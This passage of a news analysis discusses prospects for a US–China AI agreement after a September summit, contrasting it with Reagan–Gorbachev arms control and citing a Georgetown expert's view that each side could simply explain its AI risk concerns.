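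A CNN analysis published by the Greek news site Newsbomb compares the September summit unfavourably with the meetings at which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated cuts in nuclear weapons. It suggests that a comparable agreement today would limit AI development or open each country's AI industry to the other. But Reagan and Gorbachev signed their first arms treaty in 1987, 24 years after the US–Soviet hotline opened. Inspectors could count the missiles that treaty abolished, whereas an AI agreement would be harder to verify because nobody yet has a reliable way to check what an AI company is training.

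Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, one of the more hopeful experts, told VOA that the most realistic aim was for each country to explain which AI risks worry it and what it can do about them at home. The two governments could do that without trusting each other much or giving up any ground in the AI race.
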